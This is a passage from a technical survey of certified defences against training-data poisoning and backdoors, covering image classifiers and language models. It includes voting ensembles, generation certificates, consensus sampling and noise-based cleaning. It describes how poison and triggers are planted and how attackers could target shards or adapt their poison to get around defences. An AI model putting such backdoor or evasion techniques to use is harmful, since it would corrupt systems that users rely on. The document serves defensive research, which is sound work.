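Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, also describe temporal aggregation, which they had proposed in separate work. It trains the base models on data collected in different periods. Its guarantee depends on when an attack starts and how long it lasts rather than on the number of poison samples, so its results are not included in the table above.

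In a simple version, a developer might split five years of data by month and train one model on each month. An attacker who was active for three months could affect only three of the 60 models, however many poisoned samples they planted. By the same calculation as before, an answer that led by 31 votes would still win if the attacker poisoned 15 months of data.

Splitting the data by month works well against attackers who can post a lot of material in a short time, such as someone with a network of automated accounts. However, the developer needs trustworthy dates. These should record when the crawler collected each page, because an attacker can write any date on the page itself. A single malicious edit that stays online could still reach dozens of models if the crawler copies the page every month and each copy goes into that month's data.

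### Attacks that change only labels

Voting can tolerate far more poisoned data if the developer knows that the pictures are clean and only the labels might be wrong. This could be the case when a company collects its own photographs and pays outside workers to label them.

Levine and Feizi designed a version of DPA for this case. It first trains a shared model on all the pictures, without their labels, to learn useful visual features. It then trains a simple classifier for each shard, using these features and the shard's labels. Each classifier benefits from every picture in the dataset, but a wrong label can still affect only one classifier.

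On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 shards, clean accuracy was 89.0% and the median radius was 392 changed labels. Ordinary DPA with the same number of shards reached 44.5% accuracy and had no median radius. The improvement depends entirely on the pictures being unpoisoned, because a clean-label attack could poison the shared features and so affect every vote.

A 2026 result suggests that this kind of defence may not need so many shards. DPA's proof assumes that one changed label can always turn a base model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand, then finds the fewest an attacker would need to turn enough models to change the ensemble's prediction.

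Suppose ten models vote 7 to 2, with one vote for a third class. The attacker has to switch three votes from the first class to the second, so the usual certificate, which assumes that one changed label can switch a model's vote, covers two changed labels. If the calculation shows that switching any one model's vote takes at least 40 changed labels, the attacker needs at least 120, and the certificate covers 119.

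On CIFAR-10, 10 shards with this extra information gave a median radius up to 26.5% larger than 1,000 shards with the usual certificate. The main results apply to idealised neural networks of infinite width, for which the team could calculate the exact number of labels. They also applied their method to networks of ordinary size, using an existing certificate that they describe as loose and that earlier work had tested only on small networks. The method covers changed labels, not added or altered pictures. Still, the results show that some of the apparent need for hundreds of shards arises because the usual certificate underestimates robustness.

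### How much poison any defence could tolerate

Better voting rules have raised certified accuracy by only a few points. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, offer an explanation. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which any learning method can reliably classify a given input, and let N be the size of the possibly poisoned training set. They conjecture that

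largest number of poison samples any defence can tolerate ≈ constant × N/n

The reasoning is that a learner needs at least n examples to understand the task. If a dataset of N examples contains N/n poisoned ones, a random draw of n examples will include one on average, so the learner can no longer count on getting enough clean examples.

Wang and colleagues proved the relation for a few simplified tasks. In one, the learner can already sort pictures into classes and only has to learn each class's name. With 100 classes, it needs on the order of 100 examples. An attacker who swaps the names of two classes throughout the dataset alters about 2% of it, and no method can detect the swap from the data alone. In another task, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorise each answer separately. With a million equally common inputs, it needs on the order of a million examples,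 and an attacker can change one answer by altering only about one example in a million. They also proved the relation for classes that form round clouds of points.

A more general argument compares two possible worlds in which the correct answer differs. Let δ be the largest difference in any event's probability between the two worlds. If δ is 0.01, a learner needs on the order of 1/δ = 100 clean examples to tell which world it is in. An attacker can make data from one world indistinguishable from data from the other by changing, on average, a share δ of the examples, here 1%. The more examples a task takes to learn, therefore, the smaller the share an attacker needs to poison to corrupt it.

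If the conjecture is true, no other defence could do better than DPA by more than a constant factor. A developer could make N/n shards of n examples each, which would give every base model enough data to be accurate. Most of the models would then agree, and the certified radius could approach half of N/n. The constant factor could still matter in practice, since a defence that tolerates 100 poison samples is much more useful than one that tolerates 10.

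Models that learn from fewer examples would then make the defence stronger. If each model needs half as much data, the developer can make twice as many shards at the same accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested this by training DPA's base models with better augmentation, which makes altered copies of each picture. They report that this doubled DPA's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB without reducing accuracy.

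Conversely, a defence that clearly beats DPA must contain a better way of learning from little data. Nearest-neighbour defences, which classify a picture by the labels of the most similar training examples, had appeared much stronger than DPA. But when Wang and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour method as the base model for DPA, the result was about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defences.

Levine and Feizi tested an extreme case, telling handwritten 1s from 7s. They first sorted the pictures into two groups without using labels, then gave each of 13,007 base models a single label. Each model only had to learn which group was which. Certified accuracy was 95.5% even when an attacker could change 5,952 labels, or 46% of them.

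Pretrained models may offer the same advantage because they can learn a new task from a few examples, but the developer may then have only a few examples to divide. *FCert* (2024) reports that bagging and DPA give weaker guarantees than are possible in this situation.

The conjecture assumes a strong attacker, who knows what clean data looks like and can both add and remove examples. An attacker who can only post comments on websites may need more poison than the conjecture predicts. The conjecture also applies to each input separately. A model needs few examples to recognise a common digit but may need a huge dataset to learn about a subject that appears once in a million pictures, so rare subjects are the easiest to poison.

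### Tests on ImageNet

Voting also requires more computing time. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that a developer may have to train and store thousands of models, then run all of them for each prediction. Wang and Feizi tested whether smaller base models could reduce the computation and storage required. They used a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, each shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

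They reasoned that a model trained on less data does not need to be as large, so they divided the width of each layer (roughly, the number of features it computes) by √k. Computation grows with the square of the width, so k narrow models should together take about as long to classify a picture as one wide model. Training should be faster, because each picture goes through only one narrow model.

The table shows the results on one GPU. "Within 100 guesses" means the correct class was among the top 100 of the 1,000. The last column gives the attack success rate of a simple backdoor with 32 poison samples.

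| Shards | Correct first guess | Correct within 100 guesses | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 pictures | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds | 70.3% |
| 3 | 35.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours | 26.6 seconds | 54.2% |
| 4 | 32.1% | 92.0% | 3.3 hours | 29.9 seconds | 56.9% |
| 7 | 26.0% | 88.7% | 3.0 hours | 44.7 seconds | 47.4% |
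| 9 | 23.6% | 86.9% | 2.9 hours | 56.0 seconds | 50.6% |
| 16 | 18.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds | 22.5% |

Training was faster with the defence than without it, but classification was slower, partly because the last layer, which scores 1,000 classes, does not shrink as quickly as the others.

The loss of accuracy is a much bigger problem. With 16 shards, the share of correct first guesses fell by almost two thirds, yet the certified radius could be at most 8 in a dataset of 1.28 million examples. Most of the loss seems to come from dividing the data rather than narrowing the models. A single model as narrow as those in the four-shard test got 50.7% right when trained on all the data, while the four-shard vote got 32.1%.

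Wang and Feizi recommend estimating the number of shards before building the whole system, by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples a model needs to reach the desired accuracy. To check an estimate of 16 shards, for instance, the developer can train one model on a sixteenth of the data, which took about 0.2 hours here. The vote will be somewhat more accurate than that model, but usually not by enough to make up for a poor one. With 16 shards, voting raised accuracy from 10.9% to 18.3%.

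### Protection beyond the guarantee

The backdoor in these tests was a black square in the middle of the picture. Wang and Feizi added it to randomly chosen training pictures and changed their labels to one target class. A filter would easily find the wrong labels and visible squares, but DPA does not filter, so the attack was a reasonable test of voting alone. The study reports attack success rates but not certified accuracy.

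When the trigger was a square of 16 by 16 pixels, using 16 shards reduced the attack's success rate with 32 poison samples from 70.3% to 22.5%, even though 32 is far beyond the largest possible radius. With 384 poison samples, the attack succeeded in more than 96% of cases at every shard count. A single-pixel trigger was harder for the models to learn. With 1,281 poison samples, the single-pixel attack succeeded in 67.4% of cases against one model and 0.35% against 16.

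Dividing the dataset leaves the percentage of poison in each shard about the same but reduces the number of poison samples in each. In the single-pixel test, each of the 16 shards contained about 80 poison samples. The undefended model had barely responded to that trigger even with 384, so 80 were too few to teach it to a base model. At a fixed percentage of poison, an attack becomes weaker as the dataset shrinks, which Wang and Feizi call "poisoning overfitting". This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the dataset.

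A vote among 16 models can multiply the number of poison samples an attack needs, if it needs a certain number per model. An attacker who could choose the shards would need just over half as many, because poisoning a small majority of the shards is enough to win the vote. DPA's original hash makes this easy because it depends on the sum of a picture's pixel values, which anyone can adjust. Wang and Feizi multiplied each value by a random weight before adding them up, so an attacker who does not know the weights cannot target particular shards.

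This extra protection would disappear against an attack that depended only on the percentage of poison, since every shard would have the same percentage as the full dataset. Wang and Feizi suggest that attackers could try to design such an attack.

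## Voting defences for language models

Voting can also protect a language model's answers, but the proof used for image classifiers does not apply directly. An image classifier gives each picture one label, while a language model writes one token at a time and chooses each based on the text so far, including the tokens it has already written.

Suppose a developer applies Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) to each token of an answer, and the tenth token has a certified radius of 20 but the second has a radius of 3. An attacker with four poison samples might change the second token. The models would then continue from a different text, and the votes that gave the tenth token its radius would no longer apply.

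Treating the complete answer as one label avoids this problem but splits the votes among so many answers that none gets a useful lead. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token answers, and models that agree on the substance will rarely write the same one.

### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, define two guarantees for generated text:

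- **Stability** at a budget of r means that no r changes to the training data can change any token of the answer.
- **Validity** at a budget of r means that no r changes can make the model produce a particular harmful output, which the developer has named in advance.

Stability suits text in which every detail matters, such as the quantities in a chemistry procedure. For most answers it is stricter than necessary, because a harmless change from "You should" to "Please" would violate it. Validity allows such changes, but it covers only the outputs on the developer's list, so an attacker could still get the same dangerous advice into the answer in wording that is not on the list.

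### Counting the votes an attacker needs

DPA's usual calculation gives the stability of a single token. For validity, Ghitu and Wicker developed Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), which finds the fewest votes an attacker must switch to make a chosen token win.

Suppose 20 models, each trained on its own shard, have written "Mix bleach with" and now vote on the next word. The attacker wants them to choose "ammonia", which produces a toxic gas when mixed with bleach. For simplicity, each word here is one token.

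| Next word | Votes | After 3 switches | After 5 switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| cold | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| ammonia | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| warm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attacker's best strategy is to take votes from the leading word and give them to "ammonia". After three switches, "water" is tied with "cold", so the attacker has to take votes from both. The fifth switch puts "ammonia" ahead. With only four, "ammonia" would have six votes and at least one of the other two words would still have seven.

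The certified radius against "ammonia" is therefore 4. Comparing "ammonia" with "water" alone would give a radius of only 3, because it leaves out the vote needed to overtake "cold". The stability radius is 1, since switching two votes from "water" to "cold" would change the answer to "Mix bleach with cold", which is harmless.

As with DPA, the calculation assumes that one poison sample can make a model vote for anything, and it also covers prompts that contain a backdoor's trigger.

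### From tokens to phrases and conversations

To extend stability to a longer answer, the models vote on one token at a time, adding each winner to their text before the next vote. If the attacker cannot change the first token, every model sees the same text when it votes on the second, and so on. The stability radius of the answer is the smallest radius of any of its tokens.

For validity, the software gives the models the beginning of the harmful phrase and counts the switches needed to get the next harmful token. Ghitu and Wicker again use the smallest number for any token, which is safe but too cautious for a complete phrase. In the bleach example, the models write "Mix bleach with" without any poisoning, so the smallest number is zero. But the attacker needs every token of the phrase, including "ammonia", which takes five switches. The largest number would therefore also be valid and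 would give a much better bound.

Voting on every token is slow, because no model can continue until all the others have voted. In phrase-level voting, each model writes several tokens on its own, and the software counts identical phrases as votes for the same option. With five-token phrases, checking validity takes about a fifth as much computation. But "with cold water" and "with some water" count as different votes, and longer phrases split the votes further.

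In Ghitu and Wicker's tests, five-token phrases gave guarantees similar to those for single tokens, and phrases later in an answer were often more robust than earlier ones. This was because the models tended to fall back on stock refusals such as "I am sorry, I can't help you with that", especially when each shard held little data. A high radius can therefore mean that the models agree on an unhelpful answer.

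The multi-turn guarantee covers several prompts at once. If a user asks "Are you sure?", the attacker may need the model to repeat the dangerous advice. The attacker then has to win both votes with the same poisoned shards, even though a different set might have worked best for each. Ghitu and Wicker calculate how many prompts one set of poison samples could affect using mixed-integer linear programming, a method for finding the best combination of whole-number choices.

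### Choosing tools with 500 models

Their largest experiment tested whether an attacker could make an AI agent call the wrong outside program, or tool. They divided 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open chat model with about a billion parameters, on each shard. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the table, the radius is the smallest number of poison samples that could make an attack succeed.

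| Version | Correct tool | Median radius | Time per answer on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40% | None | 0.3 seconds |
| 500 models, last 3 of 16 layers fine-tuned | 54% | 163 | About 25 seconds |
| 500 models, all layers fine-tuned | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |

A median of 249 is almost the highest possible with 500 models, so nearly all the models must have chosen the same tool in at least half of the test cases. The figure corresponds to 0.5% of the training set if the attacker adds examples, and to about half that if the attacker alters existing ones.

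The models could also agree on the wrong tool, as the ensemble was wrong in a third of cases. The published figures show only that at least 17% of cases had both the correct tool and a radius of 249 or more, although the true share is probably much higher. The test was easier than protecting free text because Ghitu and Wicker counted every other valid tool call as harmful, which makes the task close to ordinary classification with 150 labels.

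The paper does not report the accuracy of a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples. The rise from 40% to 67% therefore shows that the ensemble learned from its data, but not how much accuracy the developer lost by dividing the data.

Fine-tuning took less than two hours on one GPU, so the main computational burden is answering queries. Running the models in parallel could bring the delay back to 0.3 seconds, but each answer would still take 500 times as much computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers reduces that computation, because the other 13 are identical in every copy and need to run only once per token, but it also lowers accuracy and the median radius.

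### Guarantees for preference training

Ghitu and Wicker next protected the stage at which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. They divided an Anthropic dataset of such judgements into 20 shards and trained a copy of each of three small language models on every shard. A vote among 20 models can withstand a poisoning budget of at most about 9, and only if the vote is almost unanimous.

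The table shows results for the first token of the answer, which matters because attackers can often get around a refusal by changing "Sorry" to "Sure". The run-off column adds the second round of voting from Run-Off Election. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the attacker provably could not induce the first token of a chosen unsafe answer.

| Model | Poisoning budget | Stable, plain vote | Stable, with run-off | Harmful token blocked (TPA) |
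|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 94.6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMo-1B | 9 | 45.5% | 62.0% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 1 | 86.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma2-2B | 9 | 9.6% | 42.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 1 | 91.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 9 | 22.5% | 53.9% | 38.6% |

At a budget of 9, the run-off gives the best protection even against a chosen harmful token, because preventing any change to a token also prevents a change to the harmful one. The comparison is inexact because the validity tests used less randomness in choosing tokens.

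Stability faded quickly over longer answers. At a budget of 1, it lasted about six tokens on average with the plain vote and eight with the run-off. At a budget of 9, it lasted about one token at best. TPA's validity guarantee lasted longer, at 20 to 25 tokens for a budget of 1 and eight or nine for a budget of 9. Blocking a specific harmful continuation is much easier than keeping the wording of a whole answer unchanged.

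Ghitu and Wicker report much higher validity when they certify batches of 100 prompts together, between 92.6% and 99.0% for the first token at a budget of 9. These figures look too high. In the separate count for OLMo-1B, 17% of prompts already failed at a budget of 7. If the harmful token started with no votes, the leading token on those prompts had at most about 14 of the 20 votes. Poisoning nine shards at random would give the harmful token nine votes and leave the leader with only about eight on average. Even random poisoning should therefore break most of those prompts, yet the batch calculation has only 1% failing.

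The printed formula may explain the discrepancy. It treats models that do not yet vote for the harmful token as impossible to change, but the accompanying proof describes the opposite. The batch figures need to be recalculated before anyone relies on them.

### A practical attack on 10% of the data

The third experiment used an attack from PoisonBench, a set of poisoning tests that other researchers published in 2024. Ghitu and Wicker altered about 10% of the preference data so that the preferred answers mentioned a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The trigger was "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt. They measured how much more often the subject appeared than in answers from a cleanly trained model.

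The table gives this increase in percentage points, first for a single model and then for 20 models voting on each token. These are the results with more random token choices, which usually made the attack stronger.

| Model | Immigration | Trump | Starbucks | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 15.7 → 0.0 | 47.0 → 1.9 | 37.1 → 3.0 | 48.9 → 5.7 |
| Gemma2-2B | 3.3 → 0.4 | 5.9 → 1.6 | 8.4 → 0.9 | 13.3 → 1.1 |
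| Qwen1.5-4B | 40.5 → 2.9 | 32.3 → 1.5 | 11.9 → 0.2 | 31.1 → 1.9 |

The ensemble did better in every case, but the voting guarantee does not explain the improvement. When an attacker poisons 10% of a large dataset that is then split into 20 shards, every shard contains poison. The poison could therefore have changed the votes of all 20 models, but the proof covers at most nine or ten changed votes.

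Differences in training may explain part of the improvement. The single model trained on the full preference dataset for 5,000 steps, while each model in the ensemble trained on its shard for only 250, which kept the total amount of training equal. At 80 examples per step, the setting for OLMo-1B and Gemma2-2B, the single model processed about 40,000 poisoned examples, counting repeats. Each model in the ensemble processed about 2,000, so it had much less opportunity to learn the backdoor.

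Voting may well have helped too. If each model mentions Tesla occasionally and at different points in its answer, the majority will rarely choose it. To separate the two effects, Ghitu and Wicker would have needed to measure the attack on one model from the ensemble, or on a single model trained on the full dataset for 250 steps, but they report neither. They also measure only how often the attack works and how well it stays hidden, so their results do not show whether the ensemble learned people's preferences as well as the single model did.

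### What protecting pretraining would take

In all these experiments, every voter starts from a copy of the same pretrained model, and the guarantee depends on that model being clean. If an attacker had poisoned the pretraining data, all 500 copies could contain the same backdoor. They might then vote unanimously for the harmful output, and the software would report the largest possible radius.

To cover pretraining as well, the developer would have to pretrain every voter separately. Under DPA's rule, withstanding the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues planted for their gibberish backdoor takes a lead of

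2 × 250 + 1 = 501 votes

and even with a unanimous vote that takes at least 501 separately pretrained models. If 70% of the models voted for the winner and 20% for the runner-up, it would take about 1,000.

The table applies this to the largest model in that study, which had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the table gives computation relative to training that one model.

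| Plan for 501 models | Parameters per model | Tokens per model | Total tokens | Training computation | Computation per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the data and shrink the models to match | 26 million | 519 million | 260 billion | 1/501 | About the same |
| Divide the data and keep the model size | 13 billion | 519 million | 260 billion | About the same | 501 times |
| Give each full-size model a full dataset | 13 billion | 260 billion | 130 trillion | 501 times | 501 times |

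The first plan needs little computation, but each model would be far too small to be a useful assistant. The second trains large models on much too little text. The third avoids both problems but needs 501 times as much data and computation, and no two models can share training data.

Far fewer models might stop this attack in practice, since it failed with 100 poisoned documents. If a developer divided the corpus among three models, each shard would contain only about 83 of the 250 poisoned documents. But the defence would not be guaranteed to work, and an attacker who knew about it could plant 750 documents instead.

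### Cheaper alternatives

A developer could use fewer models by proving that changing a vote takes more than one poison sample. If they could prove that changing one pretrained model takes at least 101 poison documents, 250 such documents could change at most two models, and a lead of five votes would be enough. Mohgaonkar and colleagues achieved this kind of improvement for wrong labels. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* gives guarantees for a single model without changing how it trains, but its tests covered energy use, medical images and driving. Nobody has published a comparable proof for pretraining a large language model.

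Protecting a pretrained model while adapting it to a small classification task takes much less computation. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses models such as CLIP, which can compare pictures with text. The method measures the distance between a new picture and each labelled example, discards the largest and smallest distances in each class, and averages the rest. This limits how far a few poisoned examples can move the average. The method also compares the picture with the name of each class, which the attacker cannot alter.

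On a set of ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy with three poisoned examples was 92%, compared with 70% for FCert, an earlier method that ignores the class names. Checking five test pictures took less than 0.9 seconds. But the newer method chooses among a few labels rather than writing text, and it assumes that the pretrained model is clean.

For generated text, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare how probable a complete answer is under several models. The developer chooses s, the number of models out of k that are assumed to be safe. The software picks a model at random, generates an answer, and accepts it with probability

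(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give the answer) ÷ (average of all k probabilities)

If the software rejects the answer, it tries again, up to R times, and then declines to respond. Suppose a backdoored model gives a dangerous answer a probability of 0.9, while two safe models each give it a probability of one in a million. With s = 2, the software accepts that answer about once in 300,000 times. Kalai and colleagues prove that the overall chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

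An attacker has to put the same backdoor into more than k − s models to escape this bound. That helps if the models have separate training data, but protecting pretraining this way is still expensive. If 250 poisoned documents can corrupt 250 models, the developer again needs 501 models, because the bound on how often the system declines to respond requires a majority of them to be safe. With 251 models, at least one would be safe and the limit on risk would still hold, but the attacker could make the system decline every request.

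Even clean models may decline to answer too often, because they rarely produce exactly the same long answer. If two models overlap by 90% at each token, their overlap over 100 tokens could be as low as about 0.003%. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes excluding models that the software identifies as unsafe during sampling.

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed to answer prompts by using several models only to create training data for one final model. They fine-tune a separate "teacher" on each supplier's data. The teachers then together write new answers to the training prompts. In the simplest version, the score of each possible next token is the lowest probability that any teacher gives it. If one teacher gives a planted token a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.001, its score is 0.001. The software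 rescales the scores to add up to 1 and chooses a token. Finally, the developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the pretrained model, the "student", on the new answers.

In one test, two suppliers both taught the model to end its answers with a joke, but each also planted a different opening word. The student included the marker that introduces the joke in 94.1% of 320 answers and never used either opening word. Consensus sampling returned no answer to any request in the same test, because neither teacher was likely to write the other's complete answer.

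A harder test used four teachers that all learned to recognise what a user was asking for. One to three of them also trained on bad medical advice. Here the software kept a change from the pretrained model only if all four teachers had moved in the same direction. The student recognised 86.4% to 87.5% of requests correctly, compared with 65.8% for the pretrained model, and gave bad medical advice in 2.5% to 5.0% of answers.

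Requiring all the teachers to agree can also remove useful behaviour. When one of four suppliers did not teach the joke, the unanimous rule produced no joke markers in 128 answers. Requiring only three teachers to agree restored the markers in 104. In the medical test, however, the three-teacher rule produced bad advice in 36 of 80 answers when three teachers had trained on such advice.

This method can tolerate a supplier that poisons everything it delivers, which would exceed almost any limit on the number of poisoned examples. But the developer has to know which data came from whom, and one attacker posing as several suppliers could create false agreement. Narang and colleagues did not test suppliers who adapt their data to the rule, and they did not prove that the method protects a model. A voting guarantee would also hold for the student if the prompts were clean and every new training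 answer were provably stable, because poison could not then change the student's training data. In Ghitu and Wicker's experiments, stability against a single poisoned sample lasted only six to eight tokens on average.

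## Altering the training data: augmentation, added noise and paraphrase

A developer can also leave poison samples in the training set and try to make them harmless. Many poison samples depend on precise patterns, such as faint changes to thousands of pixels. Cropping a picture of a dog or adding a little noise may destroy such a pattern, but the picture will still look like a dog. A developer who alters every example may therefore disable the poison and keep the useful content without knowing which examples an attacker has changed.

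Gradient Matching, one of the attacks in the EPIC tests described earlier, shows why this can work. It alters pictures so that their average gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the target picture with the wrong label. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, plotted the model's loss around such pictures and found that each effective poison sits on a narrow peak. A small further change to the pixels moves the picture off the peak, and its gradient no longer matches the one the attacker needs.

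Altering the data is much less effective against poison that does not depend on fine detail. If an attacker labels a picture of a dog "cat", the cropped picture still shows a dog and still has the wrong label.

### Artists who alter their own pictures

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes Nightshade, a tool that artists use to protect their work. It subtly alters their pictures before they post them, so that AI systems have more trouble learning from them. For a developer who trains on the altered pictures, they are poison samples.

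Cleaning methods that remove an attacker's pixel changes from training pictures may also remove changes that artists make to protect their work. Bhat, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in *PureGen* (2024) that attacks which lower a model's overall accuracy arguably have ethical uses in protecting privacy and creators' work, but they still included one such attack in their tests. *ECLIPSE* (2024) presents a cleaning method aimed specifically at attacks of this kind.

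### Mixing and cutting pictures

Developers of image classifiers routinely use augmentation to improve accuracy, so it is a convenient defence. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested four stronger kinds than the usual crops and flips:

- **Mixup** blends two pictures and blends their labels in the same proportions.
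- **CutMix** pastes a rectangle from one picture onto another and mixes the labels according to area.
- **Cutout** blacks out a rectangle and keeps the label.
- **MaxUp** makes several altered copies of each picture and trains on the copy with the highest loss. Borgnia and colleagues used four cutouts per picture.

For mixup, the software draws a random number λ between 0 and 1 and calculates

new picture = λ · x₁ + (1 − λ) · x₂

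new label = λ · y₁ + (1 − λ) · y₂

If x₁ is a picture of a dog, x₂ is a picture of a cat and λ is 0.7, the model trains on an overlay of the two pictures with the label "70% dog, 30% cat". CutMix uses the same formula for the label, but replaces a rectangle covering 30% of the first picture with a patch from the second.

A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one picture while it still classifies similar ones correctly. Borgnia and colleagues reasoned that mixup makes this harder because the model's output has to change gradually between training pictures, which leaves less room for small, irregular exceptions.

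Their first test used a crude backdoor on CIFAR-10. They added a 4-by-4-pixel patch to pictures of one class, left the labels correct, and checked whether the patch made the model assign pictures from another class to that class. The figures are averages of four runs.

| Augmentation | Attack success, all pictures in the class patched | Clean accuracy | Attack success, 10% patched | Clean accuracy |
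|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 85% | 57% | 94% |
| Mixup | 100% | 85% | 42% | 95% |
| CutMix | 36% | 94% | 23% | 95% |

CutMix often cuts the patch apart or covers it, while blending pictures keeps the whole patch but makes it fainter. The nine-point accuracy gain from CutMix that Borgnia and colleagues emphasise was mostly a repair of damage from the attack. When every picture in a class has the patch, the model can learn to recognise the class by the patch alone and then fail on ordinary pictures of it. With ten classes, failing on one loses about ten points of accuracy. When only 10% of the class was patched, the model had to learn what the objects looked like, and CutMix raised accuracy by one point. The percentage of the class that is patched therefore matters in this attack, as well as the number of patched pictures.

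The second test used Gradient Matching. The attacker poisoned 1% of the training images and changed no colour value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the adaptive version, the attacker prepared the poison using a model trained with the same augmentation the developer used.

| Augmentation | Success of the ordinary attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
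| Crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Mixup, two pictures | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four pictures | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp with four cutouts | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

These results do not support the paper's title. The three methods that lowered accuracy by less than one point let the adaptive attack succeed at least 60% of the time. Only MaxUp reduced the attack's success rate to 20%, and it lowered accuracy by six points. Four-way mixup seemed just as good as MaxUp when the attacker had not prepared for it, but it did worse against the adaptive attack.

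CutMix is the only method that did better against the adaptive attack. Borgnia and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker cannot predict where the rectangle will fall. That may be right, but they report averages over only 20 runs, so a gap of 15 points could easily be chance.

Later evidence for augmentation is weaker still. Sleeper Agent is a clean-label backdoor attack designed to withstand crops and flips. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, it succeeded 83.5% of the time against an undefended model and still succeeded 69.8% of the time against one trained with strong augmentation, which barely reduced the model's accuracy.

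Attackers can also exploit augmentation software. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) demonstrates three backdoors inserted during augmentation and urges developers to inspect any outside augmentation code they use. In such an attack, the stored images could be clean and pass every hash check, because the tampering happens after the developer loads them.

### Noise that leaves predictions unchanged

Random noise can break up a faint pattern, but enough noise to do so may also hide details the model needs. Liu and colleagues, the same three researchers who developed EPIC, therefore add some of the noise only where it does little harm. Their method has three steps:

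1. Train the model for five epochs with random noise on the pictures, so that it has a rough idea of each class.
2. For each picture x, find the largest noise ε that barely changes the model's prediction. This is the "friendly" noise, and it stays the same for the rest of training.
3. In every later epoch, train on x + ε + μ, where μ is fresh random noise.

To find ε, the software minimises

D(f(x + ε), f(x)) − c · ‖ε‖

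Here f gives the model's predicted probabilities, D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, ‖ε‖ is the size of the noise, and c is the weight given to that size. No colour value may change by more than 16. The resulting noise falls mostly where the model's answer is least sensitive and leaves the rest of the picture almost untouched. Poison in those untouched areas would survive, so the method also adds random noise everywhere.

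The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a version whose random part moves every colour value up or down by 16. The number after Gradient Matching is the largest change the attacker made to any colour value.

| Attack | Training | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence | Test accuracy without defence | Test accuracy with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Matching, 8 | From scratch | 50% | 0% | 93.6% | 91.6% |
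| Gradient Matching, 16 | From scratch | 75% | 0% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| MetaPoison | From scratch | 45% | 20% | 87.6% | 90.8% |
| Sleeper Agent | From scratch | 91.7% | 31.2% | 93.4% | 91.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer learning | 100% | 35% | 92.1% | 79.4% |
| Feature Collision | Transfer learning | 100% | 30% | 92.1% | 79.1% |

The method works best against Gradient Matching, although the 0% for the stronger version comes from only 20 poisoned datasets. A true success rate of 14% would still produce no successes in 20 attempts about 5% of the time. For MetaPoison, only the defended model was trained with augmentation, which explains why accuracy rose and may also explain part of the fall in attack success.

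In transfer learning, the method lowered accuracy by about 13 points and still let roughly a third of attacks succeed. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of only a slight drop in performance. Accuracy probably fell because training changes only the last layer, so the earlier layers cannot adapt to noisy pictures. EPIC had reduced the success rates of the same two attacks to 1% and 0% without losing accuracy, so it seems the better choice for a developer who starts from a pretrained model.

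It is also unclear how much the friendly noise contributes. Liu and colleagues separately tested each kind of noise alone, at double strength, against Gradient Matching. The attack succeeded 10% of the time with friendly noise and 0% with random noise drawn evenly between −32 and 32. Accuracy with that random noise was 91.6%, which is as good as the complete method in the table. Two other kinds of random noise lowered accuracy by about two points more. The simplest explanation is that some kinds of plain random noise are enough against this attack, but 20 datasets are too few to tell the options apart.

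Liu and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker would have to prepare for an impossible number of noise patterns, since two possible values for each of p pixels give 2^p patterns. But poison that works for a good sample of patterns may well work for the others, and attackers already get around random crops and flips in this way.

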